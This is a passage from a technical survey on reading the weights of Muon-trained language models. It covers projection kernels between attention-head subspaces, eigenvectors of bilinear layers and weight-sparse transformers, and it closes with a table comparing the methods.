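The method's main advantage for Muon-trained models may be how it handles attention. Most query and key pieces had weight in every head, and one pair accounted for attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing the pair's contribution removed that attention wherever it had been strong. A separate SVD of each head would split this function up, and the problem could be worse under Muon if Muon spreads functions over more heads, as the small counting task suggested. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their model with Adam. If a Muon-trained model of similar quality needed many more pieces per token,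 the extra directions would probably be in use, and a flat spectrum alone could not explain the difference.

### Comparing whole subspaces

Some questions don't require individual directions. To find out whether a later head reads what an earlier one writes, a researcher can compare the subspace spanned by the earlier head's output weights with the one spanned by the later head's query, key or value weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues do this with the *projection kernel*:

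PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₕ

where the θs are the principal angles between the two subspaces. To compute it, one finds perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace, puts them in the columns of U and U′, and adds up the squared entries of UᵀU′. Any basis for the same subspace gives the same result. In GPT-2-small, the kernel runs from 0 to 64, and unrelated subspaces score about 64²/768 ≈ 5.3.

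Over all pairs of heads in GPT-2-small, the kernel and the composition score gave similar rankings, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19, so the two measures rank the connections a researcher would look at first differently. In a two-layer model, the kernel was high only for the two pairs that link previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. Only one of these pairs stood out clearly by composition score, and many other pairs also had relatively high scores.

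The projection kernel gives all of a head's directions equal weight. This suits heads with a flat spectrum, where no direction is much stronger than the rest and ignoring strength loses little. If two GPT-2-small heads share one direction exactly and are otherwise unrelated, the kernel is about 6.2, barely above chance, even when the shared direction holds half of each head's energy. The composition score is better at finding a single strong connection in such uneven heads.

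The kernel doesn't show what the two heads share. Yamagiwa and colleagues give some indication of this by ranking tokens by the length of their projection onto a head's subspace, as in the rotation-invariant lists described earlier. They center and normalize the token vectors first. For a full-rank square matrix, the kernel is always at its maximum, so it is as uninformative as such lists. They also tested BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B, but no model whose developers report using Muon.

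Work on activations gives another reason to prefer subspaces. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) decomposes a language model's activations with quadratic functions and reports that the recovered subspace was stable even though the individual components were not.

### Architectures with readable weights

Developers can also choose an architecture that makes the weights easier to read. A *bilinear layer* replaces the nonlinear part of a feed-forward layer with the product (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), which multiplies two linear functions of the input entry by entry. For any output direction u, the layer's output along u is then xᵀQx for some symmetric matrix Q, which has an eigendecomposition:

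xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector vᵢ is an input pattern, and its eigenvalue λᵢ determines how strongly that pattern raises or lowers the output. The researcher has to supply u, for example the unembedding vector of a word.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, used eigenvectors computed from the weights to interpret image classifiers without input data. In networks trained on handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors resembled strokes of the digit, and keeping only a handful per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. The top eigenvector had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 with its counterpart from another training run, depending on model size. Pearce and colleagues also found a small circuit in a language model that flips the sentiment of the next word after "not".

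Like singular vectors, eigenvectors can rotate a lot under small changes to the matrix when their eigenvalues are close. For the digit 5, the four strongest negative eigenvalues were −0.18, −0.16, −0.13 and −0.10. The first two differ by only 0.02, so a change to Q that couples their eigenvectors with strength 0.01 would rotate both by 22.5 degrees. The signs help when two eigenvalues have similar magnitudes but opposite signs. Eigenvalues of 0.14 and −0.13 are 0.27 apart, whereas the corresponding singular values would differ by only 0.01.

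Muon needn't make these eigenvalues equal. Suppose W and V are square and exactly orthogonal, and let pₐ be the weight of the a-th product in the output along u. Before one symmetrizes Q, its singular values are the sizes |pₐ|, which can vary widely even though all the singular values of W are equal, as are those of V. Training the same bilinear model with both optimizers and comparing the gaps between Q's eigenvalues would show whether the gaps persist in practice.

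Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers match standard gated layers when trained for the same time and do marginally worse when trained on the same amount of data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes an activation function meant to close this gap while keeping the spectra interpretable. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) measures the similarity of two bilinear networks from their complete weight tensors rather than from individual directions.

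A *weight-sparse transformer* goes further by making individual weights interpretable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train with AdamW and set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero after every step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. For simple Python tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

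*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tested whether single weights are interpretable over the full training distribution. A language model wrote a short description of when each weight matters, and the researchers checked each description on new data. By this test, 17–35% of the non-zero weights were interpretable in two sparse models and 5–9% in two dense ones.

A matrix can be sparse and have a flat spectrum. A 1,000 × 1,000 permutation matrix, which only reorders its inputs, has one non-zero entry per row. All its singular values are one, so its singular vectors are arbitrary, but its entries still show which input goes to each output.

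Muon would not favor such a matrix, because rotating the gradient rotates Muon's update in the same way, so no set of coordinates is special. Adam's update does depend on the coordinates, since it handles each entry separately. In a weight-sparse model trained with Muon, any meaning in the coordinates would therefore have to come from setting entries to zero.

The main drawback of these models is that they are extremely inefficient to train and run, according to Gao and colleagues, who also had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations, but call those results preliminary. A bridge could in principle connect a sparse model to a dense model trained with Muon, in which case the dense model's singular vectors would be irrelevant.

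### How the methods compare

The sensitivities in the table are expectations from linear algebra, and "none known" means no known test on Muon-trained weights.

| Method | What fixes the directions | Data needed | Expected sensitivity to a flat spectrum | Tests on Muon-trained weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SVD | Gaps between singular values | No | High | Compression only |
| SVD re-ranked by token variance | The same gaps, as data change only the order | Yes | High | None known |
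| Covariance-weighted SVD | Gaps after weighting by the inputs | Yes | Low if input variances differ | Compression only |
| Contrastive covariance | Pairs that differ in a chosen feature | Yes, with chosen features | Low | None known |
| Linear probes | Labels | Yes, with labels | Low | Wider margins than with Adam |
| Varimax | Sparse loadings | Only if the loadings are activations | Low within a well-separated group | None known |
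| Parameter decomposition | Few active pieces per input | Yes, with long training | Low, though more pieces may be active | None known |
| Projection kernel | Nothing, as it compares subspaces | No | Very low | None known |
| Bilinear eigenvectors | Gaps between eigenvalues for a chosen output | No | Moderate | None known |
| Weight-sparse training | Zeros in the weights | Not to read single weights | Very low | None known |
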